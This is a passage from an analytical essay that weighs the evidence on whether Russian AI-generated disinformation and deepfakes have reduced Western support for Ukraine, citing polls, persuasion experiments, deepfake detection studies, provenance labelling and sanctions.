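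A more recent German poll found much less support for Ukraine. In November 2026, *Most Germans now oppose arming Ukraine. Far-right voters resist hardest* (Katola, 2026) reported that support for weapons deliveries had dropped 13 points in a year, and that 88 percent of voters for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) were opposed. Support may have fallen after the spring, but the questions also differ. Eurobarometer asks about an existing policy that the EU pays for collectively, which is easier to agree with than German deliveries.

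In 2024, the pollster YouGov asked people in Britain whether they preferred to support Ukraine until Russia withdrew, even if the war lasted longer, or to encourage a negotiated peace, even if Russia kept some Ukrainian territory. The share who preferred support until withdrawal fell from 50 percent in January to 36 percent in December. The question measures patience with the war more than willingness to fund Ukraine, because someone who wants negotiations may still favour sending weapons until a deal is reached. The British government increased its military aid in 2025.

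In the United States, the share of people who told the Pew Research Center that their country was giving Ukraine too much support rose from 7 percent in March 2022 to 31 percent in late 2023, and was still 30 percent in early 2025. But when Gallup asked a similar question, the share who thought the country was not doing enough jumped from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent in March 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office and quarrelled publicly with Zelensky.

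### What else could explain the decline?

The cost of the war affected opinion from the start. In September 2022, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Support for Ukraine is declining slightly* reported that willingness to pay more for energy independence had fallen 10 points in Germany and 12 in Belgium since March. Isabell Hoffmann, who ran the survey, attributed this to inflation and the start of the heating season. Energy prices may have had a similar effect in 2026. According to the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), the spring interviews took place just after a war with Iran had sharply raised them.

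That war also competed with Ukraine for people's attention. In autumn 2025, 26 percent of Europeans named Russia's invasion as the most important issue facing the EU, more than named any other issue. By spring 2026 the share had dropped to 20 percent, behind the Middle East. American-led peace talks had still produced no result by then. Some people may think more weapons are unnecessary because they expect a settlement, while others may think more weapons are useless after watching talks fail for a year.

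Voters also take cues from the parties they support. Pew found that the share of Republicans who thought the United States was giving Ukraine too much rose from 9 percent in March 2022 to 48 percent in late 2023, while far fewer Democrats came to agree. Americans in both parties could see the same Russian fakes but were hearing different messages from their leaders.

In Poland, support fell most sharply in 2024 and 2025. Polish farmers and hauliers had blocked the Ukrainian border, the dispute over the wartime massacres in Volhynia had revived, and both main candidates in the 2025 presidential election proposed cutting payments to Ukrainian refugees. Ukrainska Pravda notes in its analysis that these events coincided with the fall, but that the surveys don't show they caused it. Disinformation also circulated in Poland throughout the period, and the surveys don't show that it caused the fall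 either.

None of these explanations rules out an effect from Russian fakes. A Pole who is already annoyed about the border may be more likely to believe an invented story about refugee benefits, and the story may make the annoyance last longer. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to know which Poles saw the story and what they thought beforehand.

One crude test is whether support fell most in the countries Russia targeted most. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that the Storm-1516 network concentrated on Germany and France from January 2025, and that its 34 false claims about them had 274 million views by February 2026. Yet support for EU-financed arms fell by 11 points in Germany and 10 in France over four years, slightly less than the EU average. It fell by 17 points in Belgium, which was not one of the network's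 main targets.

This is weak evidence against a large effect, because other networks were active in other countries, part of the decline came before Storm-1516 changed its focus, and German and French support might have held steady without the fakes. But if 274 million views had changed many minds, one would expect these two countries to stand out at least a little.

Support for a policy can also fall without people accepting Russia's account of the war. In the spring 2026 Eurobarometer, 83 percent had a negative opinion of Russia and 76 percent wanted the EU to keep supporting Ukraine until there was a just and lasting peace. A 2026 poll by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found that Europeans saw Ukraine as an ally or partner and firmly opposed importing Russian energy, but had doubts about admitting Ukraine to the EU or sending peacekeepers, according to ZN.ua's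 *Європейці підтримують Україну, але вагаються в питаннях вступу до ЄС*.

### What happens to people who see the material?

The best study of real exposure to Russian disinformation concerns an older operation. Before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and linked their answers to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. They could then compare changes in opinion between users who had and had not been exposed to the Russian accounts.

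One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Russian accounts, and most were strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. Users also saw far more posts from ordinary news organisations and politicians than from these accounts. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The study covers one platform and one operation. It did not examine Facebook or the Democratic Party emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, which received enormous news coverage. A sample of about 1,500 could also miss a very small effect. Effects are also hard to detect in a general election, because most Americans already have firm opinions about presidential candidates. Their opinions about a Ukrainian minister's finances may be weaker and easier to change.

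Experiments find much larger effects. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns, had GPT-3, an early language model, write new ones making the same arguments, and tested both sets on 8,221 Americans. Among people who had not read an article, 24 percent agreed with its main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 percent of those who read the AI version. The gap between the two versions disappeared when a person edited GPT-3's instructions or discarded its worst articles.

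Reading one article raised agreement by about 20 points, while months of exposure on Twitter had no detectable effect. This is probably mainly because people in an experiment have to look at the material, whereas on a social network they can scroll past it, and most are never shown it. Goldstein and colleagues also measured agreement straight after reading, and asked about specific claims that many participants would not have thought about before. Someone can accept that a particular sanction failed without changing their mind about sanctions in general.

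Fake video seems to be no more convincing than fake audio or text. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger presented Americans with invented scandals about a politician as deepfake videos, audio recordings or text. Up to half of the 5,750 participants believed the deepfake, but the other formats fooled people about as often. This suggests that a faked document or a misleading caption can deceive people as well as a deepfake, with less effort.

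Conversation with a chatbot may be more effective. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Conversations changed opinions considerably more than written messages did, and part of the change remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Both results would suit an influence operation, but it would first have to get people to spend several minutes talking to its chatbot. The Russian networks with the best-documented campaigns mostly publish videos and articles instead.

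### How many people can one clip persuade?

A made-up example shows how much the answer depends on persuasion as well as views. Suppose a fake has one million views, from 500,000 real people in a country with 60 million voters. If it persuades 1 percent of them to oppose aid, it gains:

500,000 × 0.01 = 5,000 people

A clip that persuaded 5,000 people would change the minds of about 0.008 percent of the electorate, far too few for any opinion poll to detect. Moving national opinion by one percentage point would mean persuading 600,000 people, which would take 120 such clips, each persuading a different 5,000.

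The 1 percent is an assumption. If the clip were as persuasive as the articles in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, it would persuade about 100,000 people, or 0.17 percent of the electorate, but only if everyone watched it attentively and nobody forgot it. Many viewers may also live in another country or already oppose aid. For most of the campaigns whose reach researchers have checked, the audience size is more doubtful than the persuasion rate. Doppelganger averaged about 104 clicks per campaign, so at 1 percent an average campaign would have persuaded about one person.

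The first of several good replies to this calculation is that it covers only one clip and so leaves out the effect of repetition. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, found that people rated a false headline as more accurate if they had seen it once before, even when it carried a warning from fact-checkers. The effect was small, and it did not make people believe completely absurd statements. But "Ukraine is corrupt" isn't absurd, and a European who follows the war online may have seen it in hundreds of forms.

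A small number of people can also decide a close vote. Moldova's referendum on EU membership in October 2024 passed by about 10,500 votes, so it would have failed if roughly 5,300 people had switched sides. Russia would still need to reach enough persuadable voters before a close vote, and it tried hard to do so in Moldova and lost.

The reply about political leaders has the most evidence. In late 2023, while Congress was arguing about a large aid package, the story about Zelensky's yacht reached JD Vance and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who supported the package, said some colleagues had objected that Ukrainians would buy yachts with the money. The package did not pass until April 2024, and Ukrainian troops ran short of ammunition in the meantime. Most of the delay came from a dispute over security at the Mexican border, so the yacht story was at most a minor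 cause. Still, a false story that gives a few legislators an excuse to oppose aid may weaken Western support more than one that persuades thousands of voters.

### The liar's dividend

The remaining reply is that fakes can do damage by making people doubt everything, even if they persuade no one of a particular lie. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. More of them were unsure whether it was real than were deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

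This kind of doubt helps people with something to hide, because they can dismiss genuine evidence as a deepfake. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. If a drone films soldiers shooting prisoners, for example, their commander can say that the video is a deepfake. The claim only has to give the commander's supporters a reason to ignore the video, and it becomes more believable as deepfakes become more common.

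Twomey, Ching, Aylett and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem in the war in Ukraine. Their paper, *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, is the research behind Lero's account of the fake Zelensky surrender. They read 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war from the first seven months of 2022 and sorted them by theme. Much of the misinformation they found came from people who called real videos deepfakes. Some users believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them. The researchers also found that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes could undermine trust in genuine videos.

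The study shows that this happens but not how often. Every tweet in the collection mentioned deepfakes, so people who were thinking about deepfakes are overrepresented. Most people who accepted the footage they saw from Ukraine had no reason to post about deepfakes. Many of the mistaken users also seem to have been sincerely suspicious or confused, but a liar's dividend requires someone who benefits from the mistake.

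In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling a true report misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the report as misinformation. This won back some support when the report was written, but did little when there was a video. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, and people may come to trust video less as deepfakes improve.

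Russia denied evidence without deepfakes in April 2022, when its officials said that the bodies of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, were part of a staged provocation. Western governments did not believe them and increased their aid.

There is little sign so far that general distrust is rising in the countries Russia targets. In spring 2026, trust in the EU rose to 51 percent, three points higher than the previous autumn. It rose by 11 points in France, one of Storm-1516's two main targets. It was highest, at 61 percent, among people aged 15 to 24, who presumably see more AI-generated video than older people do. Trust in the EU isn't the same as trust in the news, and alarm about the United States may have pushed it up. But McManus says the fakes are meant to erode institutional trust, among other things, and by this measure it rose.

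### Does falling support lead to less aid?

Germany is the best place to test the last step because it is a large donor where opinion has clearly changed. Its military aid was about €2 billion in 2022, €5.4 billion in 2023 and a reported €8 billion in 2024, according to *The Kremlin's Cognitive Assault on Europe* (Landrum, 2026). Vlahčević Lisinski gives €9 billion for 2025, and Katola reports that Germany gave €11.5 billion in 2026, a third of all aid from Ukraine's partners. These sources may count aid slightly differently, but Germany clearly gave more every year while its voters became less enthusiastic.

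In the United States, by contrast, military aid fell by 99 percent in 2025, according to Vlahčević Lisinski, even though Gallup had found a jump that spring in the share of Americans who wanted to do more for Ukraine. Aid fell because the new president had a different policy, and majority support for helping Ukraine did not prevent it.

Governments can ignore public opinion for years, particularly on foreign policy, which rarely decides how people vote, but not necessarily forever. If the AfD entered the German government, the change in opinion since 2022 would start to matter a great deal, and a study that ended in 2026 would have missed that effect. Berry (2026) argues in *Europe Struggles to Sustain Support for Ukraine* that long-term aid depends on whether European leaders have the political will to compromise. Their willingness depends partly on what they think voters will tolerate.

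### The arms factory in Grossenhain

Landrum, a former information operations officer who teaches at the US Army War College, describes a case where he thinks Russian propaganda did reduce Western help. In 2023 the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall planned a factory in Grossenhain, a small town in Saxony, but never built it. The town council had written to Chancellor Olaf Scholz asking him to stop the project, and the AfD had organised a protest and a petition. A councillor said she could imagine that Putin felt squeezed by NATO's approach, and an AfD member of the state parliament said Western aid was putting everyone at risk.

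Landrum concludes that Russian talking points had entered local politics and produced a "tangible" strategic effect. The opposition was real, and Russia promotes some of the arguments it used. But Landrum presents no Russian post, payment or contact connected with the protest. People in Saxony could worry about war with Russia without Russian influence, especially if an obvious military target was to be built in their town. Landrum also quotes a conservative state legislator who found it hard to explain to people why they should support Ukraine, but this is a remark about voters, not a Russian talking point.

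It is also unclear how much the protest contributed to the cancellation. Companies compare several sites before they build, and Landrum does not quote Rheinmetall on its reasons. A manufacturer can expand elsewhere, so the loss of one site does not mean that Ukraine received less ammunition, and German aid continued to grow.

The case would be stronger with a trail of evidence like the yacht story's, such as an invented claim that appeared first on a Russian site and then in a speech at the protest.

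### Hungary's election in April 2026

In Hungary the campaign against Ukraine came from the government. Viktor Orbán, prime minister since 2010, told voters that his opponent, Péter Magyar, would drag the country into the war and send its money to Kyiv. His party, Fidesz, used AI-generated images to make the point. In one video, a little girl waits for her father to come home, and the next scene shows him being executed at the front. Magyar's party, Tisza, won the election anyway.

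The result is evidence against the idea that frightening AI videos win elections. Fidesz had far more money than any Russian network, could publish openly in fluent Hungarian, and had most of the country's media on its side. It still could not make fear of Ukraine matter more to voters than the economy and corruption, Magyar's main subjects.

But the campaign may have changed opinion about Ukraine. Hungarian support for EU-financed arms fell by 23 points after 2022, the largest drop in the table above. In the latest survey, completed a week before the vote, only 34 percent of Hungarians supported the arms, but the anti-Ukrainian party still lost. People can agree with a party about Ukraine and vote against it for other reasons. Magyar had also said he would not send weapons, so voters who opposed military aid did not have to choose Orbán.

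Fidesz's AI videos were domestic campaigning, and Orbán had his own reasons to run them. A party that publishes an AI video under its own name is responsible for it, even if the message suits Russia, so counting these videos as Russian disinformation would wrongly attribute them to Moscow. Vlahčević Lisinski cites the election as a case where gaps in the regulation of online platforms combined. Russian networks may have promoted the same themes, but that would be a separate operation that needs its own evidence.

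The election also affected aid more directly than any poll. EU leaders had agreed in December 2025 to lend Ukraine €90 billion, more than Germany gives in several years, but Orbán's government then held up the loan. *European Union (EU) Assistance to Ukraine* (2026), by the EU Delegation to the United States, records that leaders agreed a loan of $104 billion on 23 April, less than two weeks after the vote. The delegation calls this loan "additional", but its size and its split between military and budget support match the €90 billion loan, so it is almost certainly the same money.

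### Are the effects exaggerated or undermeasured?

Sceptics can point to many alarming predictions that did not come true. Officials warned of disinformation before the 2019 European elections, but Marconi (2023), in *Disinformation ahead of the EU Parliamentary Elections*, found little evidence that it had much impact. Politicians who lose an election benefit from large numbers, as contractors and detection companies do, because they would rather blame Moscow than their own campaign. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the Social Design Agency misled its paymasters about its success.

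The opposing argument is that researchers have mostly looked for effects in the wrong way. *Cause for concern* (Hoyle and Šlerka, 2024) gives several reasons why influence is hard to measure. Researchers seldom know what people thought before seeing the material. Personal experience and political beliefs also affect opinion. A campaign that fails to change views about the invasion may still change views on a domestic subject such as energy prices, where researchers studying Ukraine would not notice the effect.

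CREST, a British research centre on security threats, also distinguishes acute effects, which follow a single event, from chronic ones, which build up over years. Most studies can detect only acute effects. An operation might also strongly affect a few people, such as a minister's advisers, or work indirectly by damaging a country's reputation among its allies. A survey of voters would not detect either of these effects. CREST concludes that no adequate method exists for estimating the effects on Britain, and that the government could easily overestimate or underestimate them.

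Hoyle and Šlerka propose looking for other signs of success, such as politicians repeating a Russian story. They describe how the KGB did this during the Cold War by tracking foreign discussion of its stories and policy changes that helped the Soviet Union. They mostly use stories that would not exist without the Kremlin, to avoid crediting it with opinions people already held. This rule is sensible because a senator who mentions Zelensky's yacht has probably encountered a fake, directly or indirectly, but may have decided without Russian influence that the war costs too much.

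Their own historical example shows how easily polls can mislead. Between 1964 and 1966, the share of French people with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 25 to 35 percent, while favourable opinions of the United States fell from 52 percent in 1964 to 22 percent in early 1967. The KGB was running influence operations in France at the time and could have claimed credit. But the Vietnam War was also escalating, and President de Gaulle had just made a state visit to Moscow. The historian Christopher Andrew thought the KGB had some influence, but not a decisive one.

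The argument that effects are undermeasured is right about the methods, but it doesn't show that the effects are large. If no study can detect a chronic effect, there is no evidence for one. The available results make it unlikely that single fakes often changed many people's votes or their views on aid. If they had, studies like the one by Eady and colleagues should have found some trace of it, and heavily targeted countries should have moved further than others. Everything published so far is compatible with either a slow effect of a point or two on national opinion over four years or no effect at all.

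Social media companies could narrow that range. When a platform identifies a Russian fake, it could hide it from everyone except a randomly chosen group, then survey both groups about Ukraine. Because chance would decide who could see the fake, users' earlier opinions would not skew the comparison. Many people would find it hard to accept a platform knowingly leaving disinformation online for some users. A less troubling version would compare users who saw a fake in the hours or days before its removal with similar users who did not.

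CREST thinks the Russian operators who produce the fakes probably believe their work contributed to the current state of Western politics. That belief would give them reason to continue, whether or not it is correct.

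## Would the report's remedies work?

Ward lists McManus's three remedies as detection, public awareness and allied coordination. Detection software works much less well on social media than in the laboratory. Warnings and lessons help people reject false claims, but the benefit is modest and tends to fade, and they can also make people doubt true news. Two Russian-backed websites stopped publishing regularly after British sanctions, but five months later Britain was sanctioning their replacements.

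### How detectors work

A deepfake detector scores how likely a video is to be fake. Developers train it on labelled examples, and the user sets a threshold above which to treat a video as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine videos.

Some detectors search each frame for faint patterns that generators leave behind. Others track how the picture changes between frames. The newest use AI models that can interpret a scene and produce a written explanation of what looks wrong with it.

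Social media platforms discard fine detail when they compress every upload to save space, and each repost compresses the video again. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, measured the damage using 10,000 clips, about 70 percent of them made or altered with AI. More than half of the source videos showed subjects such as crime, disasters and war. The researchers simulated the compression used by TikTok, X, WhatsApp and three other platforms, applying it up to 20 times.

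Detectors are often measured by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores 50. One of the best detectors fell from 93 percent to about 50 within five rounds of compression. When the 18 detectors were each limited to wrongly flagging 1 percent of real videos, the best caught 14 percent of the fakes.

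New generators cause a separate problem, because a detector learns the flaws of the fakes in its training data. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on videos from seven recent generators, each showing one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The detectors had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. One detector scored 94 percent on another set of face fakes but only 50 percent on the new videos, and the best of the nine scored 70 percent on them.

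The results for war footage are no better. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate fake videos from the first frames of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They then tested several kinds of detector, including two existing AI models fine-tuned to recognise generated video. Those two models caught an average of 46 percent of the fakes, and 1.4 percent after the researchers simulated sharing the videos on social media.

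These three studies mostly tested free research software, so they may understate the performance of tools that newsrooms and analysts can buy. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested academic, government and commercial detectors on political deepfakes that had circulated online since 2018. It found that paid tools did better than free ones, but that all of them struggled and simple alterations could fool them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that in an earlier test on deepfakes shared in 2024, no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy.

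### Can people tell the difference?

Shykula and colleagues also showed the videos to people, who recognised 52.6 percent of the fakes and 76 percent of the real clips. The paper's subtitle says we can no longer tell fake from real, which is a little too strong. Random guessing would get half of each right, and the participants averaged 64 percent. The participants also saw only five seconds of silent video, without the caption, account name or voice that might reveal a fake on X.

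Liu and colleagues asked 212 students and 13 AI specialists to judge whether 22 clips were real or fake. The participants caught 45 percent of the fakes and wrongly rejected a third of the real videos, and the specialists did no better than the students.

How often people recognise AI-generated video depends heavily on the model that made it. The reviewers who worked with Liang and colleagues recognised 69 percent of the clips from open-source models but only 41 percent of those from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, one of the two public models that ISW's software linked to false Russian captures of Ukrainian towns. Cloned voices may be even harder to recognise, which would make it difficult to spot the fake academics by ear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 percent of the time.

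### The base-rate problem

Even an excellent detector makes mostly false accusations if fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, with a detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real videos:

Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False alarms: 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

Share of flags that are right: 950 ÷ (950 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9%

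More than 98 percent of the flagged videos would be genuine. If a person needed five minutes to check each one, reviewing them all would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work.

The assumed false-alarm rate is realistic, but the assumed catch rate is generous. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test on still images, found that general-purpose AI models wrongly flagged an average of 5.6 percent of real photographs and caught only 52 percent of AI-generated images. Specialist forensic tools wrongly flagged 18 percent of the photographs. The best video detector in the test by Liu and colleagues would produce fewer false alarms among the million videos (about 10,000) but catch only 141 of the 1,000 fakes.

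The same imaginary detector is much more useful to someone who already has a reason to suspect a video:

| Fakes among the videos checked | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

The rows near the bottom of this table apply to ISW's analysts, because they run the software only on flag videos that contradict what they know about the front line. The rows near the top apply to a platform that scans every upload. McManus's call for investment in detection therefore makes more sense for helping investigators than for removing videos automatically.

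Investigators can also expose fakes by checking their sources. They found the original recording of Ronald Hutton's lecture, and they traced the number on Zelensky's supposed Dubai contract to a plot of land elsewhere in the city. Better AI generators won't make either check harder, because neither depends on the quality of the fake. Source checks also work on forged documents and other fakes made without AI, in which an AI detector has nothing to find.

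### Provenance data and labels

Another approach is to prove that genuine material is genuine by attaching a signed record, called provenance data, to each file. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. A camera or editing program writes a record of the file's origin, later changes and any use of AI, ties the record mathematically to the file, and signs it with a digital certificate. If someone then alters the file, the record no longer matches. Leica put the system into a consumer camera in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

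Screenshots and most uploads to social media remove the record, so viewers can't tell from a missing record whether a video is real. The record could help a broadcaster such as France 24 if it signed everything it published and viewers could see the signature on every platform. Viewers could then recognize a fake France 24 report by its missing signature.

Platforms are far from reliably labelling AI videos. The Washington Post posted a Sora video containing a signed record of its origin on eight of them. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was artificial, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. AI generators had mostly marked their output. The test files listed in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), from companies including Adobe, Google and OpenAI, contained a machine-readable AI signal before upload.

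Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in October 2025 that five large platforms had correctly labelled only 169 of 516 AI-generated test posts, or about a third. It again found inconsistent labelling in March 2026, when it tested more than 200 new images and videos. The rate is lower for actual misinformation. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found that, in a European sample, only 16.5 percent of false or misleading posts with AI images or video had a visible label. The unlabelled posts probably include many whose makers had removed the signal or used a tool that never added one.

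An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture or sound. Google's version is SynthID, which OpenAI has also adopted. OpenAI's checking tool can't yet check video, only still images and audio, according to an EBU Spotlight guide for journalists. A Russian contractor can also run an open model on its own computers and leave out the watermark.

### Do warnings and lessons help?

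Researchers have tested several ways of raising public awareness, and correcting a specific false claim has some of the strongest results. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran the same kind of experiment in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the false claim had raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

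That is encouraging, but the participants read the corrections because the researchers provided them. By its operators' count, the Dubai apartment story had about 200 times as many views as its refutations. Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, also has limited reach. Ivanov cites an analysis which found that only about one in ten proposed notes becomes visible, and fewer on the polarised subjects where readers most need them.

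General advice reaches people before they see a particular lie. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) tested a short list of tips that Facebook had given its users, such as checking the source and looking for other reports. Among Americans, the share who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32 to 24 percent, and part of the improvement remained several weeks later. In a mostly rural part of northern India, the tips had no effect.

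**Prebunking** means explaining a trick before people encounter it. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) made short cartoons about techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language, and ran two of them as advertisements on YouTube. When asked within a day which technique a made-up post used, viewers answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than people who had not seen the cartoons. The effect is small, but advertisements are cheap and can reach millions of people who would never take a course.

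The effect of such training also wears off. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that written and video lessons can stay effective for about a month, that games lose their effect sooner, and that reminders help. A campaign shortly before an election or a vote on aid might therefore do more than a single lesson at school.

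Warnings on individual videos have limited effect. Ivanov quotes a 2026 study by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky in which a deepfake still influenced people who had been specifically warned that it was fake, even if they believed the warning. Viewers of a labelled deepfake of a weeping Ukrainian conscript might therefore still think that conscripts are desperate, even though they know the video is fake.

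Efforts to counter misinformation can spread distrust. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones.

The second effect, lower belief in true news, can matter more than its size suggests because most news is true. Suppose a Pole reads 98 true stories and two false ones in a week. If tips made this person 10 percentage points less likely to believe each false story and 1 point less likely to believe each true one, they would on average prevent belief in 0.2 false stories and about one true story. These numbers are invented, but they show why a trial should also measure belief in true news. The risk is also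 a reason to teach specific tricks, such as the copied web address or the academic who disappears from view before the political part begins, rather than give general warnings that any video could be fake.

None of these experiments measured whether the participants became more willing to support Ukraine.

Governments can also prebunk. In early February 2022, American officials announced that Russia was planning to stage and film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence*, from the American think tank CSIS, credits the wider release of intelligence about the Russian build-up with helping to motivate European governments to resist. It isn't publicly known whether the announcement stopped the video. Because the officials had intelligence about a specific plan, they could warn people about it without casting doubt on everything else.

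### The society's own proposals

The Henry Jackson Society set out its ideas in more detail in *Governing the Machine*, published in May 2026, a month after McManus's report. Ivanov makes five recommendations for Britain:

- Fact-checkers should use AI to find suspicious posts and propose responses, while people make the final decisions.
- The state should pay to train one specialist teacher for every year group, from primary school to university.
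- Every pupil and student should have a compulsory weekly class on disinformation, AI and social media.
- Governments, platforms and AI developers should be more open about what they do, and labels on AI-generated content should be mandatory.
- The government should keep revising these policies and invest in them over the long term.

The first proposal avoids part of the base-rate problem, because Ivanov wants software to look for coordination as well as fakes. An AI model can group posts with the same story in German, Polish and French, and show who published them and when. This method works on Doppelganger's articles whether or not a person wrote them. It would also flag ordinary people who share a popular opinion, so the human check is essential.

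The compulsory classes would reach people who skip existing courses, which mostly attract those who are already careful. But a five-year-old who starts them in 2027 won't vote until the late 2030s at the earliest. Teachers would also need a lot of help first. Ivanov cites American research in which only 13 percent of teachers felt able to detect and critically analyse AI-generated content, compared with 38 percent of students. People are bad at spotting recent deepfakes, so the lessons should probably spend little time on strange hands and flickering mouths, and more on finding the original source. No trial has yet tested a weekly class that lasts for a whole school career, so its effect could be much larger than that of a list of tips, or could fade in the same way.

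Mandatory labels have all the same problems as provenance data. The people making deepfakes of Ukrainian soldiers would not comply, even though honest companies would. Ivanov accepts this, calling transparency measures necessary but far from sufficient.

### Did sanctions and takedowns stop anyone?

Western governments have cooperated closely on naming the operators. When Britain sanctioned the Social Design Agency in October 2024, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Australia and the EU's diplomatic service joined it in condemning the firm, according to the UK government. Naming the agency has not shut it down. The EU had already sanctioned it in July 2023, and files leaked in 2026 include its projects for the same year.

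On 11 May 2026 Britain extended its sanctions to lower-ranking staff at the agency. It sanctioned 85 people and organisations that day, 56 of them for information warfare, including 49 agency employees. The UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions* lists writers, translators and video makers among these employees. By mid-July the total since October 2024 had reached 106, after Britain added ten affiliates of Rybar, a Russian media company that uses AI-generated content.

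Such sanctions freeze any assets the person has in Britain and stop British companies from doing business with them. A translator in Moscow with no foreign bank account may hardly notice, although the listing could make it harder to get a job abroad later. Sanctions on suppliers are more likely to disrupt the agency's work. In November 2025 Britain sanctioned Aeza Group, which had hosted websites for the agency's campaigns.

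The best evidence of disruption concerns two supposedly independent news sites, Euromore and Golos. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) cites leaked reports that a Russian foundation funded them to spread Kremlin propaganda in Europe. Britain sanctioned both in December 2025, and they stopped their regular operations. By May 2026 two new sites, Euroview and Govorit, had taken over their work, and Britain sanctioned those as well.

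The sanctions still have some effect when a site is replaced, because its owners have to pay for the move, find readers again and work their way back up the search results. The British government doesn't give a figure for how many readers followed the old sites to the new ones, which would help in judging that effect. The same measure would do little to Storm-1516, which abandons most of its websites after one story.

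American prosecutors seized 32 web addresses from the Doppelganger network in September 2024, but by December researchers were recording its posts about the German election. The seizure took down the copied newspaper sites at those addresses but left the network's staff, money and fake accounts in place.

Arrests are more effective. British police arrested the members of Orlin Roussev's group in 2023 and a court later sent them to prison, so the group can't put up any more false Azov stickers. But most of the agency's employees are in Russia, where British police can't arrest them.

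AI companies can close accounts without going to court. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a Russian-linked operation that used AI for social media posts and ran a website of copied or misattributed academic work. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia's Information War Against the West* (2026), OpenAI judged that the operation's audience seemed relatively small. Operators who lose an account can switch to another model. In October 2025, according to Vlahčević Lisinski, OpenAI found Russian-linked operators using DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

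CSIS argues that rules, economic ties and resilience do not sufficiently restrain Russia, and proposes that a group of willing European countries carry out their own cyber operations. The US military reportedly set a precedent on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, when it cut off the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind the fake American accounts of 2016. A similar attack could disrupt a campaign timed for a single day, but it would do less against contractors who publish all year round, and Russia might retaliate.

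### European law and American cuts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, which can include disinformation. It doesn't make false statements illegal or require platforms to delete every fake. In December 2025 the European Commission used it to fine X €120 million for misleading users with paid verification marks, keeping a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. Russian accounts had benefited from the paid marks, and obstructing researchers makes it harder for outsiders to find those accounts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation to how X recommends posts.

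Telegram is the biggest gap. Vlahčević Lisinski writes that the EU has not classed Telegram as a very large platform and that Telegram has no system for reporting disinformation. Some sanctioned Russian channels remain visible there, and copies of blocked channels continue to operate under slightly different names.

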